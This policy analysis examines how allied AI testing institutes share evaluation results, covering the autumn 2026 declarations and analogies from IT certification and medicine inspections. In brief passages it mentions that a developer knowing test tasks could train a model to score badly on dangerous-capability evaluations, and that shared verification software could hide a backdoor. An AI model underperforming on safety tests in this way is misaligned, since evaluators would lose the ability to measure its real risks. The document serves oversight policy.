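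The US government can't grant a right of equal access to models that companies own, but a promise not to obstruct such access would have ruled out the request. The United States would be less likely to make this promise than any other without an exception for national security, and the White House would have relied on that exception in September. Even if the promise had no exception, the Commerce Department could still issue another export-control directive, because national law takes precedence over the memorandum.

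Only a law or contract that bound the developers would secure British testers' access to new models. Britain could make early testing a condition of selling a model in the country, and Narayan told Sandle that the government would consider regulation if that seemed the right way to stay informed about new models. But a developer facing both a British testing law and an American export ban would obey the ban and release its model in Britain late or not at all. British companies would then have to wait for the model, while attackers abroad could use it against them as soon as it was released elsewhere.

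## Which results a government may pass on to an ally

An institute that has tested a model sometimes cannot tell its ally what it found. Some information belongs to the developer, some may be secret under national law, and some could help someone build a weapon. When the British government founded its AI Safety Institute (AISI), it promised to share evaluation outcomes with other countries where the models would be used, but only where it could do so "safely, securely and appropriately" (DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023)). Thurnherr (2025) tried to turn that kind of promise into rules in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*.

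### Thurnherr's proposal

The proposal covers what AISI and CAISI should give the Network, whose other members mostly have less access to leading developers. For any information that would be useful to share, Thurnherr asks whether it contains sensitive or proprietary material, and whether a leak could advance research on AI capabilities or harm national security. If both answers are no, the institute should share the information by default. If either is yes, it should keep the information from the Network for now, though it might still tell a trusted ally. If neither is yes but at least one is unclear, it should decide case by case.

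| Information | Claimed benefit | Claimed risk | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons on running an institute; research plans | Other institutes grow faster and duplicate less work | Low | Share |
| Standards for evaluation and risk management | More consensus, so companies face fewer conflicting demands | Low | Share |
| Testing software | Other institutes can contribute sooner | Low | Share |
| Definitions of an AI incident | International reporting becomes easier to set up | Low | Share |
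| Early research results | Less duplication; more trust | Could leak capabilities research | Case by case |
| Risk estimates and forecasts | Better foresight | Could give an attacker a reason to seek access to a model | Case by case |
| Detailed test methods | More institutes can run the tests | Could show how to bring out dangerous abilities | Case by case |
| Test results, once the model is out | Trust; a common view of what models can do | Developers may object | Case by case |
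| Reports of cyber incidents at developers | Trust; others can prepare for misuse of a stolen model | Could help thieves steal models | Withhold |
| Test results before release | Rated without explanation | Could help commercial and foreign rivals | Withhold |
| Access before release; model weights, data and algorithms | Rated without explanation | Could help commercial and foreign rivals | Withhold |

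The two questions are easy to apply, but once an item counts as useful, they sort it only by risk, regardless of how useful it is. This matters most for pre-release results, which are more useful to an ally than the same results a month later. Waiting to share them protects the developer's lead, but people in every member country may already be using the model by the time the Network learns of a danger.

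Thurnherr also counts the developer's likely anger against sharing in every case. The worry is reasonable, since a company that distrusts an institute can stop giving it models. But a company that has agreed to the sharing has little reason to object, and in 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI both worked with two governments that published their results together. Under a better scheme, the government would first ask whether the developer consents. It could then share some results in full that it would otherwise withhold.

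This leaves out a third risk, which is manipulation by developers. In its first account of its methods, the AI Safety Institute (2024) said it kept the details confidential to prevent manipulation. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model to do well on them, or to do badly on dangerous ones, so a leak to a company could invalidate a test even if no terrorist ever saw it.

Thurnherr concedes that the categories are too broad and that results are much more sensitive on some topics than on others. The scheme currently puts a finding about biased career advice in the same row as one about nerve agents.

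### Contracts, secrecy and information law

The UK government's summary of the 2024 memorandum includes an exception for contracts, and newer American arrangements add to it. Under the executive order of June 2026, early access comes with requirements on confidentiality, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). An ordinary nondisclosure clause with no exception for allies would prevent sharing with Britain, even if the developer had no objection. The obvious remedy is to name allied institutes in the contract as permitted recipients and state how much detail each may receive.

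Classification is harder to remove by negotiation. DSIT argued in 2023 that only governments can run national security evaluations, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. If testers use secret knowledge of weapons to write the questions, the results may be secret too, even for a model that anyone can buy. The American framework of August 2026 extends secrecy further. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the government does not plan to publish it, and that agencies are to hold submitted models in high-security environments with detailed records of access. Stanciuc noted that an official would not tell reporters how the government will disclose results.

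A classified result can go only to people with the right clearance, over approved systems. Four of the Network's ten members (Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States) belong to the Five Eyes. Canada and the United Kingdom plan to use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting. The other six members need separate security agreements, so anything sent to the whole Network must be suitable for the member with the fewest such agreements.

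Intelligence services also apply originator control, a rule that whoever receives a piece of intelligence may not pass it on without the consent of the service that supplied it. If CAISI gives AISI a finding on these terms, AISI cannot tell Canada until CAISI agrees. The rule is strong, but in 2010 the Court of Appeal in London ordered the British government to publish seven paragraphs based on American intelligence about the treatment of a detainee, Binyam Mohamed. It did so largely because an American court had already made the substance public. Parliament restricted such orders in 2013.

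Originator control is hard to apply to evaluations because two institutes can find the same weakness independently. AISI may share its own discovery, but if CAISI had briefed it on the same flaw a week earlier, CAISI might suspect AISI of passing on CAISI's finding. Dated test logs would show whether AISI found the flaw before the briefing. Without them, an institute might prefer not to be briefed on a flaw it expects to find itself.

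Freedom-of-information law raises the opposite worry, that the recipient will have to publish what an ally sent in confidence. In Britain this fear looks exaggerated. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which rules on refused requests, has accepted several of the exemptions that AISI would need:

- Information given in confidence. In ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the Home Office could withhold information about its evaluation of AI tools for asylum applications, partly on this ground.
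- Commercial interests. ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (2025) upheld a refusal by AISI's parent department to release everything it held on meetings with Amazon.
- National security. ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025) rejected a complaint about the use of this exemption, although the department released some of the information during the investigation.

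The law also has an exemption for confidential information from another state. AISI's own results have less protection than a partner's, because the exemption for confidences covers only what a public body obtained from someone else. To withhold a score it produced itself, AISI would have to rely on national security or commercial interests, and then weigh the public interest in disclosure.

### The EU AI Office and AISI

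The EU's AI Office has a stricter written duty to protect information than either institute. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 78*, the authorities must protect trade secrets, source code and classified information. They may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. Deletion protects developers, but it could destroy logs that a partner later wants to check. Before disclosing certain confidential information, an authority must also consult the national authority that supplied it. This is weaker than originator control because the supplying authority's consent is not required.

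For Britain, the main obstacle is the fifth paragraph, which lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities" outside the EU if a confidentiality arrangement is in place. AISI is not a regulator, as DSIT stated when it founded the institute. On a strict reading, the AI Office could not send AISI a confidential result even if Britain signed such an arrangement. The fourth paragraph preserves existing rights and duties to spread warnings across borders, so a warning alone might still be lawful. Britain could also route the exchange through one of its regulators.

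*Looking Ahead*, a policy brief from Oxford (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), describes four levels of engagement for the two bodies, given their differences. At the closest level, they solve a problem as one team, for example by testing released models together or recognising each other's results. At the second, they work separately but agree on who tests which systems and how to report scores, which could begin with a memorandum of understanding. At the third, they only keep each other informed, which the brief recommends for incidents. At the fourth, they work apart, which the brief recommends where the information is too sensitive to share, as in pre-release tests for threats to national security.

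This division is sensible, but it keeps the two bodies apart in the area where the AI Office has most to learn. The brief notes that AISI's progress on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests could be important to the AI Office, and suggests that the two could at least align the less sensitive parts. It also recommends mutual recognition, but doesn't explain how the AI Office could accept a result when it isn't allowed to see the evidence.

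The AI Office's role as a regulator causes a further difficulty, which the brief mentions only in passing. Developers voluntarily let AISI test their models, whereas the Commission can fine them. A British finding sent to Brussels could lead to an investigation. Developers might then refuse AISI access or insist on contracts that rule out sharing results with the EU.

### What even rivals could share

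Sharing results with an ally looks easier than cooperating with a rival. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies four dangers in cooperation between rivals such as the United States and China. Such cooperation could speed up dangerous AI in general, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

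They judged cooperation on evaluations and infrastructure to be harder than work on verification methods and common protocols. Evaluations are risky partly because the techniques used to draw out a model's abilities also improve its performance. Telling models to "think step by step", for example, raised their performance on many tasks. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone trying to build that ability a way to measure progress. Verification is safer because it usually confirms a claim that one side has already made. Checking whether a developer trained a model on a stated dataset, for example, reveals less than finding out what was in the data.

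However, a verification method can contain a backdoor, and inspectors in a data centre may see more than the inspection requires. Bucknall and colleagues do not conclude that rivals should avoid joint evaluations, and they see little danger in sharing general testing software such as AISI's Inspect. This agrees with Thurnherr's advice, but Thurnherr helped to write all three works, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent authors would be.

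Among allies, sabotage is much less likely and a partner's progress is less alarming. The danger of leaks remains, because it depends on how many people hold the information as well as on their intentions. The ranking therefore probably holds for allies too, though the risks are lower. The Open Skies Treaty, one of the paper's examples, is also a useful model for allies. It let countries fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Institutes could likewise agree in advance how much detail of a test each partner will see.

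### One dangerous finding at four levels of detail

Suppose AISI tests whether an unreleased American model can help with biological weapons. A group of people without training completes 12 of 20 planning tasks using the model, while a similar group using only an internet search completes five. AISI had decided beforehand that doubling the number of completed tasks would count as meaningful help, so the model has crossed the threshold. AISI could report this result in four ways.

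| Level of detail | Close ally | Whole Network | Public | What the recipient could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcripts | A few cleared specialists, on AISI's premises | No | No | Elicitation, scoring and faults in the test |
| Result of each task | Yes | Totals only | No | Whether its own tests show a similar pattern |
| Summary judgement | Yes | Yes, with the developer's consent | After repairs | Whether the judgement fits other evidence |
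| Notice that the model crossed the threshold | At once | Before release, with the developer's consent | At release or after repairs | Only that AISI made the claim |

The transcripts contain the dangerous answers and the prompts that produced them. The developer needs at least the prompts to fix its safeguards. CAISI's specialists could read the rest in a secure room without taking copies. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) has a similar procedure for companies facing fines. It lets named outside lawyers and technical experts read unredacted documents, if necessary only on the Commission's premises.

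The results of individual tasks would show an attacker which steps the model is good for, even if they look harmless. Totals are safer, but they can also reveal secret results. Suppose five of the 20 tasks draw on American intelligence, and AISI gives the Network only the score on the other 15, which is eight. If a later summary states that people completed 12 of the 20, anyone who has both scores can work out that they completed four of the five secret tasks.

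A summary judgement would cover how much the model helped, how confident AISI was, which version it tested, for how long and with which safeguards. AISI has published findings this general before. In 2024 it reported that language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions had risen from about 5% to 60% in two years, but it did not release the questions.

A notice that a model has crossed a threshold is the safest result to share, but it means little unless the recipient knows the threshold. If the American government announced that a model had crossed its secret threshold for hacking, Britain would learn only that American officials were worried. Thurnherr's scheme would keep even a notice from the Network until the model is released. That seems too strict, because a one-sentence notice reveals no method and would give health agencies time to prepare. A leaked notice could still hurt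 the developer, and thieves would learn which model to steal, so AISI should settle the terms for sharing it in its contract with the developer before the test.

### Recording what is left out

Sharing less detail also leaves a partner less to check. A Network member that receives only the summary cannot know whether AISI ran a second study that contradicted the first. If the report does not mention biology, AISI may not have tested it, may have found nothing, or may have found something alarming. The 2024 reports on Sonnet and o1 at least disclosed that biology results existed.

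The Commission's rules offer a better model. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) had warned that companies' claims of trade secrecy would make the AI Act harder to enforce. In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission can now require a company to justify each claim and give a short, non-confidential description of each piece of information it has blacked out. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

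Allied institutes have no such power over each other, but they could combine a similar rule with preregistration. AISI would give its partners a numbered list of planned tests, using general titles where necessary. After testing, it would provide either a result or an entry explaining the omission for each number. The entry would give the subject, the reason for withholding the result (contract, classification, an originator's refusal or danger to the public), the official who decided, and a date for reviewing the decision. If AISI planned 12 tests and reported results for nine, partners should find three entries. They could treat any test with neither a result nor an entry as a missing result.

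An entry could still give a false reason, so someone should inspect a sample. A cleared specialist from CAISI could do this on behalf of members that aren't allowed to see the material. Suppose the list has 20 omissions and two of the reasons are false. An inspector who picks five omissions at random has a 45% chance of finding at least one false reason, and picking ten raises the chance to 76%. Even a modest chance of detection would make a false entry risky for the official who signed it.

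The list must not reveal the withheld results. If AISI withheld biology results only when they were bad, readers could infer a bad result from each omission. The institutes would therefore have to decide before testing which subjects to withhold, and follow that decision whatever they found. AISI withheld its biology findings for both models in 2024, so readers could infer nothing about either model from the omission. Sometimes the existence of a test may also be secret, in which case only a cleared ally could see its entry. A public version of the list would help with the Paris declaration's provision on publishing non-sensitive findings, because without one a government could hide a result simply by calling it sensitive.

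A list of omissions does not reveal tests that were left off it. The developer's logs might reveal such a test, since they can record what a tester asked the model. But the Commission may require a developer to switch off this logging during its evaluations to keep its tests confidential.

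## The multilateral declarations of autumn 2026

Two institutes cannot change the contracts and secrecy laws that limit what they can tell each other. In the autumn of 2026, larger groups of governments took up the testing of AI models, though not by treaty. Norway and Finland published a joint statement as the United Nations General Assembly opened in September. France produced a declaration in November that several developers also signed, and Britain proposed a further text for 2027.

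### The Call for Control

In mid-September Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had admitted losing control of their products. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) connects the remark to Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger's public warning about how fast AI was developing. On 21 September Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal about frontier models, the most advanced AI models.

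*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, published by the President of the Republic of Finland (2026), had 22 signatories at launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Five of the Network's ten members signed at launch: Australia, Canada, the European Union, Kenya and Singapore. Britain and the United States, whose institutes had jointly tested unreleased models, did not, nor did France, Japan or South Korea. Le Monde Informatique mentioned France's absence in the headline of its article, *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

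The leaders first call on companies to develop safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators "sufficient access to assess risks". Because the request goes to companies, "mandatory" testing, read literally, would be testing that each company requires of itself, under a protocol that it wrote and could rewrite. "Sufficient" is arguably a better standard than a fixed number of days, because a more capable model takes longer to test. But the leaders did not name anyone to decide what is sufficient, and a developer in a hurry will often disagree with a tester about it.

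Second, they ask governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in all regions have access to "trusted evaluation". Access matters most to countries without a testing institute. Moldova, for instance, signed the Call but is unlikely to build an institute like AISI, so it would have to rely on somebody else's results. The Call contains no criteria for deciding whose results to trust.

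The third request goes further than anything in the bilateral agreements. The leaders want UN members to "explore" setting up a body that would write standards, "enable verification" and call governments together once models reach certain levels of ability. "Explore" is as weak here as it was in the 2024 memorandum. It is also unclear whether the body would verify that companies ran tests, that governments passed on the results, or both. Verifying the second would require governments to open their own records.

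### The Paris declaration

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the second meeting on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories as six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil-society groups. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It names nine of the companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia) but leaves out the tenth, Sakana AI, without explanation. It also leaves out the civil-society groups, so Sakana AI's absence may be an editing matter.

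Under the first of three commitments, the signatories will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The priority risks are cyber-attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control over AI systems. The signatories see a role for the Network in making methods and results easier to compare. They also agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings of our evaluations" in a standardised format and to create a public repository. The repository could hold testing tools, risk assessments, stress-test results and protocols for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

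The repository is the easiest promise to check, because anyone can see whether it exists. A standard format would also make vague reporting easier to spot. The American and British reports of 2024 mentioned only "a limited period" of access to each model, which would have stood out on a form with a box for the number of days. However, a public repository is a poor place for the most important tests, because both developers and attackers could exploit them. It will probably suit general software and tests that the institutes no longer use.

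The second commitment concerns responsibility. The signatories commit to ensure compliance with safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized". This wording would let a government adopt an ally's standard, though not necessarily accept its test results. Policy makers recognise that the law should make clear who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build in ways to shut a model down, even during training and internal use.

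The developers' promise on outside testing is much more hedged. They will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already lets in some testers on its own terms would not have to change anything.

In the third commitment, on information sharing and early warning, the signatories declare themselves committed to reporting but only "recognize the value" of strengthening current arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The scope is still wide, covering serious cyber and control incidents as well as "other material precursor signals of serious harm". A test showing that an unreleased model helps people plan a biological attack could well count as such a signal, and a one-sentence notice to allies would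 be enough to report it.

Policy makers also commit to offering whistleblowers secure, confidential channels. These may help verification more than the drafters intended, because an employee may be the only person able and willing to reveal that a company released a different model from the one it gave to testers, or that someone left out an alarming result.

Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version both list "verification" among the areas where the signatories want immediate results. The Canadian version, which still lists only the first six governments, does not. Either someone added the word late or Canada published an earlier draft. The addition makes little practical difference, because none of the three commitments gives one government a way to check another.

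### Evian and the proposed Manchester Compact

The Paris signatories list a G7 meeting on AI at Evian, France, among the efforts that laid the groundwork for theirs, but they do not credit it with any particular commitment on testing. They name the Network as a means of comparing results, so if the Evian meeting had produced its own testing scheme, they would probably have mentioned that too.

On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations should rally behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wants a deal in 2027, when Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the deal, which Britain wants to call the Manchester Compact,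 would provide for independent safety checks, incident reports and the ability of people to intervene. The deal is still an outline, and the value of its checks depends on questions that remain open: who does them, on which version of the model and with how much access.

Burnham read to the committee from a letter that AISI had sent the day before. AISI found that companies now use AI to build their next models, with evidence that this is speeding up development (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). It also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The warning strengthens the case for independent checks, but it is also a reason not to write today's methods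 into a compact that may take a year to negotiate.

### Who promises what

| | Call for Control | Paris declaration | Manchester Compact (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes on duties | Nobody directly; leaders call on companies, governments and UN members | The governments and companies that signed | G20 members, if they agree |
| What they would share | Reports of serious safety incidents | Non-sensitive findings; tools and protocols; possibly incident reports | Incident reports |
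| Deadline | None | None | Deal sought in 2027 |
| Who checks companies | Independent evaluators | National authorities and independent evaluators | Independent checkers, not yet specified |
| Who checks governments | Possibly a future institution | Nobody | Not yet specified |

Of the two finished texts, the Paris declaration is stronger on sharing because its signatories promise to publish something themselves. The Call is stronger on access and checking, but its signatories mostly ask others to act. Neither sets a deadline, so if there is no repository in 2028, the signatories can say they are still working on it.

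### What the developers' signatures change

Developers were not parties to any of the bilateral agreements, but in Paris several of them made promises alongside governments, which helps an ally in two ways. If OpenAI refuses AISI a model, British officials can now cite the company's own public commitment as well as any private arrangement. The "we" who agree to publish non-sensitive findings also presumably includes the companies, and a developer that has accepted this in principle will find it harder to insist on a contract that bars an institute from publishing anything.

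But the promise would not have helped Britain in September, when AISI did not get access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The nonprofit METR had tested the model, so Anthropic could have claimed to support independent evaluation without giving the model to any allied government. The phrase "existing practices and arrangements" could also cover an understanding that American agencies see each model first.

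The companies' presence may have weakened the wording, since a host who wants chief executives to sign has to offer a text they will accept. In September, when no developers signed, the leaders wrote of "mandatory" testing and "sufficient access". Seven weeks later, the corresponding passage used the word "appropriate" twice. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups of governments also differ.

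Signing is also a poor guide to which companies cooperate. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Google and Meta did not sign. But Google DeepMind already works with both AISI and CAISI, and several signatories build models that neither institute is likely to prioritize.

### Access without the United States and China

The leading developers are American or Chinese, but neither country joined the 20 that called for sufficient access in the September Call. On 22 September, the day after the Call's launch, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). Two days later the public learned that the White House, which has more influence over such access than any other government, had asked developers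 to hold new models back even from testers in Britain, a close ally.

Most of the signatories can put pressure on developers only by refusing to let them sell, in their own markets, models that no independent evaluator has examined. The European Commission is the most useful signatory because it can already fine developers. Small countries have little hope of making evaluation a condition of sale on their own, and even a signatory with a large market can only delay a release within its own borders.

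The absence of China and the United States limits testing in different ways. Chinese companies have released many of their best models with open weights, so an institute can test them without anyone's consent, but only after release. The strongest American models are closed, and no declaration by third countries can give an ally's testers access to them.

American absence would also hamper the institution that the Call proposes, which would need to know when a model crosses a threshold in order to convene states. The United States keeps its test of hacking ability classified and has not promised to report the results to anyone abroad, so the institution might learn of a dangerous American model from news reports.

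Stanciuc reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris discussions without signing. As a member of the Network, the United States can also help write the standard format for publishing results, though it has not promised to use it. Britain's choice of the G20 would bring both the United States and China into the negotiations. But the G20 normally works by consensus, so Burnham may have to choose between a compact mild enough for both to accept and a stricter one that a smaller group signs.

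### Do declarations prepare binding rules or replace them?

Supporters see such texts as a first step, because governments can't easily write compatible laws until they agree on what a serious incident is or what a test report should contain. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, described the aim in September as working with partners to set up "regulation on AI safety and reliability". The Paris signatories also want a predictable regulatory framework. Cooperation can also spread from one text to the next. Three days after the Paris meeting, Britain and Norway issued the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), which includes AI security.

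The Seoul summit of May 2024 is a fairly good precedent. Developers there voluntarily promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and by the end of 2025 the European Union's code of practice and a California law both called for such frameworks. Nobody can show that the promises caused this, but they gave legislators a practice to copy and made it harder for companies to call such a requirement impossible to meet.

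Most critics find the texts too weak. According to Stanciuc, the French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris declaration "lacks teeth", and the declaration contains no shared limits on risk. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) welcomes the September appeals on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank, but calls for licences before development and release, liability for companies and executives, and exclusion from the market for those that fail basic safety requirements. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), by the institute's policy director, calls for faster action against one danger in particular, the use of AI to build better AI.

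The stronger charge is that ministers and companies have an incentive to use declarations in place of law. A minister who has signed one can cite it for months when asked about AI, without introducing a bill, and a company can tell legislators that it has already accepted the duty they propose. Britain's conduct lends this some support. It signed the Paris declaration in November and proposed another international text at the end of the month, while AISI still depended on developers' goodwill for access. But EconoTimes also reports that the government plans new legislation, and AISI's reliance on goodwill began three years before the declaration, so the declaration cannot have caused it.

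The supporters' argument is stronger for testing standards than for testing access. A legislature could adopt a common report format almost unchanged once institutes have used it for a year. To enact the clause on independent evaluators, it would first have to remove the wording that lets a developer decide when evaluation is appropriate, and the developers might not have signed without that wording.

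## How allies already accept each other's tests of software and medicines

The Paris signatories want test results that institutes in different countries can compare. Governments go further in two older fields and accept an ally's result in place of their own. Dozens of countries recognise each other's security certificates for IT products, and the United States and the European Union rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories. Both arrangements took years to work properly, and they exclude some of the most sensitive cases.

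### Security certificates for IT products

The Common Criteria are an international standard for testing whether products such as firewalls, smart cards and operating systems are as secure as their makers claim. The maker writes down its claims and usually pays a private laboratory to test them. A national certification body, often part of the government's cybersecurity agency, licenses the laboratory, supervises its work, reviews its report and issues a certificate for the version of the product that was tested.

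Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, member countries accept certificates issued by other members. Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States started it in 1998. One aim of the current text, from 2014, is to "eliminate the burden of duplicating evaluations".

Certificate-issuing members have a certification body and licensed laboratories that the other members have found competent. Certificate-accepting members ("consuming" members in the text) recognise the certificates but issue none under the arrangement. Cyprus joined as an accepting member in August 2025, bringing the membership to 36, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. Britain was a founding issuer but stopped issuing certificates in 2019 and now only accepts them. A similar status might suit countries without their own AI testing institute, such as Moldova.

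Members have to recognise each other's certificates only up to a set depth of testing. The standard has seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs), which measure how deeply the laboratory examined the product. At EAL 2, the laboratory tests the product's functions with limited design information from the maker. At EAL 4, it also studies the detailed design and some of the source code, and at EAL 7 the maker has to supply mathematical proofs about the design. The arrangement normally covers certificates only up to EAL 2, but the limit can rise to EAL 4 if the test follows a collaborative protection profile, a detailed set of requirements written by experts from several countries for one type of product. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a guide from Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, explains that if a laboratory goes deeper, the other members recognise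 its work only up to the limit.

The previous version of the arrangement, from 2000, recognised certificates up to EAL 4 without a shared profile. Fourteen years later, the members kept that limit only where they had written the requirements together, so they trusted each other's deeper tests less than they had at the start. Deeper tests depend more on the tester's judgement, and the members wanted results they could compare and reproduce.

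National security is an exception. A member may decline to recognise a certificate if doing so would conflict with its own law, and in particular if it wants to use the product to protect classified information. The American certification body, which is part of the National Security Agency, also lists only products tested against requirements it has approved, and American agencies must choose from that list when they buy products for national security systems. A German certificate may therefore be valid in the United States without helping the maker sell to those agencies.

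Members judge whether each other's certificates are sound by checking the certification bodies, not by rerunning the tests. Before a country can become an issuer, experts from existing issuers follow its certification body through a real case in a "shadow certification". They look at how the body supervises the laboratory and whether it has good reasons for granting the certificate. About every five years, experts from other members observe the body at work again in a "voluntary periodic assessment".

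The arrangement is not legally binding, and its members have agreed not to enforce it in court. It has still lasted since 1998, so AI institutes would probably not need a treaty to accept each other's results. But it has not ended duplication. The EU now has its own scheme based on the same criteria, and Sweden's certification body, CSEC, has had to write procedures for running the two side by side.

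Critics have long objected that the maker chooses and pays the laboratory. The computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in his textbook *Security Engineering* that this encourages makers to look for the most lenient laboratory. Recognition strengthens that incentive, because other countries accept a certificate from the most lenient country just as they accept one from the strictest.

### Inspections of medicine factories

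Medicine makers must follow good manufacturing practice, a set of rules on raw materials, equipment, record-keeping and quality control. In the United States, inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) visit factories to check that they comply. In the EU, each country has its own inspectorate. In the past, FDA and EU inspectors sometimes inspected the same factory in the same year, even if it had a strong record, according to the FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023).

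The United States and the European Union signed an agreement in 1998 to rely on each other's inspections but never fully carried it out, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026). In 2017 they replaced the part on medicines with a new annex, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Decision No 1/2017 of 1 March 2017 of the Joint Committee* (2017). The annex required each side to assess the other's inspectorates before relying on them.

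The FDA had begun in 2014 by sending staff to observe the EU's audits of its own inspectorates. The auditors used a list of 78 indicators. FDA staff also watched each inspectorate inspect a factory, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Statement on Ensuring Patient Safety, Manufacturing Quality through EU Partnership*. Each inspectorate then had to send the FDA the audit report, four inspection reports, its written procedures, the training files of the inspectors concerned, a conflict-of-interest questionnaire and a list of the factories it oversaw. The FDA had 70 days to decide after receiving translations of everything. The EU assessed the FDA through an audit and a comparison of the two sides' rules, and finished in mid-2017.

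Under the annex, mutual reliance could not begin until the FDA had assessed eight inspectorates. The whole annex would lapse if the FDA had not assessed all 28 by 15 July 2019, provided the inspectorates had sent their papers on time. The FDA recognised the last one, Slovakia's, on 11 July, after nearly five years of work and 21 years after the original agreement. None of the seven agreements on AI testing has a deadline of this kind.

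Now that both sides have recognised each other, each normally accepts the other's inspection reports for factories in the other's territory. Accepting a report means relying only on its factual findings. If European inspectors find dirty equipment, the FDA can accept that finding and still decide for itself whether to warn the company, block its products or do nothing.

A regulator that asks for a report must receive it within 30 days. If the report doesn't settle the matter, the regulator can request a new inspection, and the partner has 15 days to say whether it will do one. The regulator may reject a report, for example because it is inconsistent or because defects have turned up in the product, but it must give reasons.

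Either side may still inspect a factory in the other's territory, but it should do so only exceptionally and must give written notice so that the local inspectorate can join. If it loses confidence in an inspectorate altogether, it can suspend recognition. The suspension must be "objective and reasoned", and if the other side or the inspectorate asks, the two sides must discuss what would end it. Reports from before the suspension normally remain acceptable. The FDA also requires each European inspectorate to be audited every five to six years, and FDA staff may observe the audit. If six years pass without one, the FDA can carry out its own.

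Since 2012, American law has allowed the FDA to give foreign governments certain trade secrets from inspections without the company's written consent. The FDA must first certify that the foreign government has the "authority and demonstrated ability" to protect them, and obtain a written promise that it will. Limits on sharing trade secrets still hamper the AI institutes. A similar law for AI would help CAISI share results with AISI, but because developers give CAISI their models voluntarily, some might respond by giving it less.

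### How many inspections the agreement saved

By December 2019, the FDA had put off 157 inspections in the EU after reading its partners' reports (Abdoo, 2019, *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex*). The EU had done 29 inspections at the FDA's request, and the FDA had done 14 for the EU. According to the FDA's 2019 annual report, quoted in the trade article *MRA*, routine inspections in the EU were cut by 25%.

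European reports replaced about 100 FDA inspections in the 2019 fiscal year, more than 160 in 2020 and almost 200 in 2023, according to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office. The FDA did 621 foreign inspections of its own in 2023. Partner inspections reached a record 198 in 2024, according to GMP Publishing's *FDA*, a trade publisher's summary of the agency's figures.

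It then fell sharply. FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* counts only 61 partner inspections in the 2025 fiscal year. An earlier dip, in 2021 and 2022, came when the pandemic had reduced inspections everywhere. A general drop in inspections doesn't explain the 2025 fall, because the FDA's own inspections rose from 972 to 1,248. Whatever the cause, regulators may not use a partner's work even when they have the right to rely on it.

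The agreement also covers less than its name suggests. Veterinary medicines needed a separate round of assessments, which the FDA finished only in May 2026, and vaccines for people are still excluded. The FDA still inspects in Europe when a partner's report covers the wrong things, when it has a tip from an informant, or when it expects to go to court. Nobody has good evidence on whether the agreement has made medicines safer. Abdoo, an FDA official, wrote that a committee of the US National Academies had found a surprising lack of data on such agreements.

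### Checking the evaluator instead of every result

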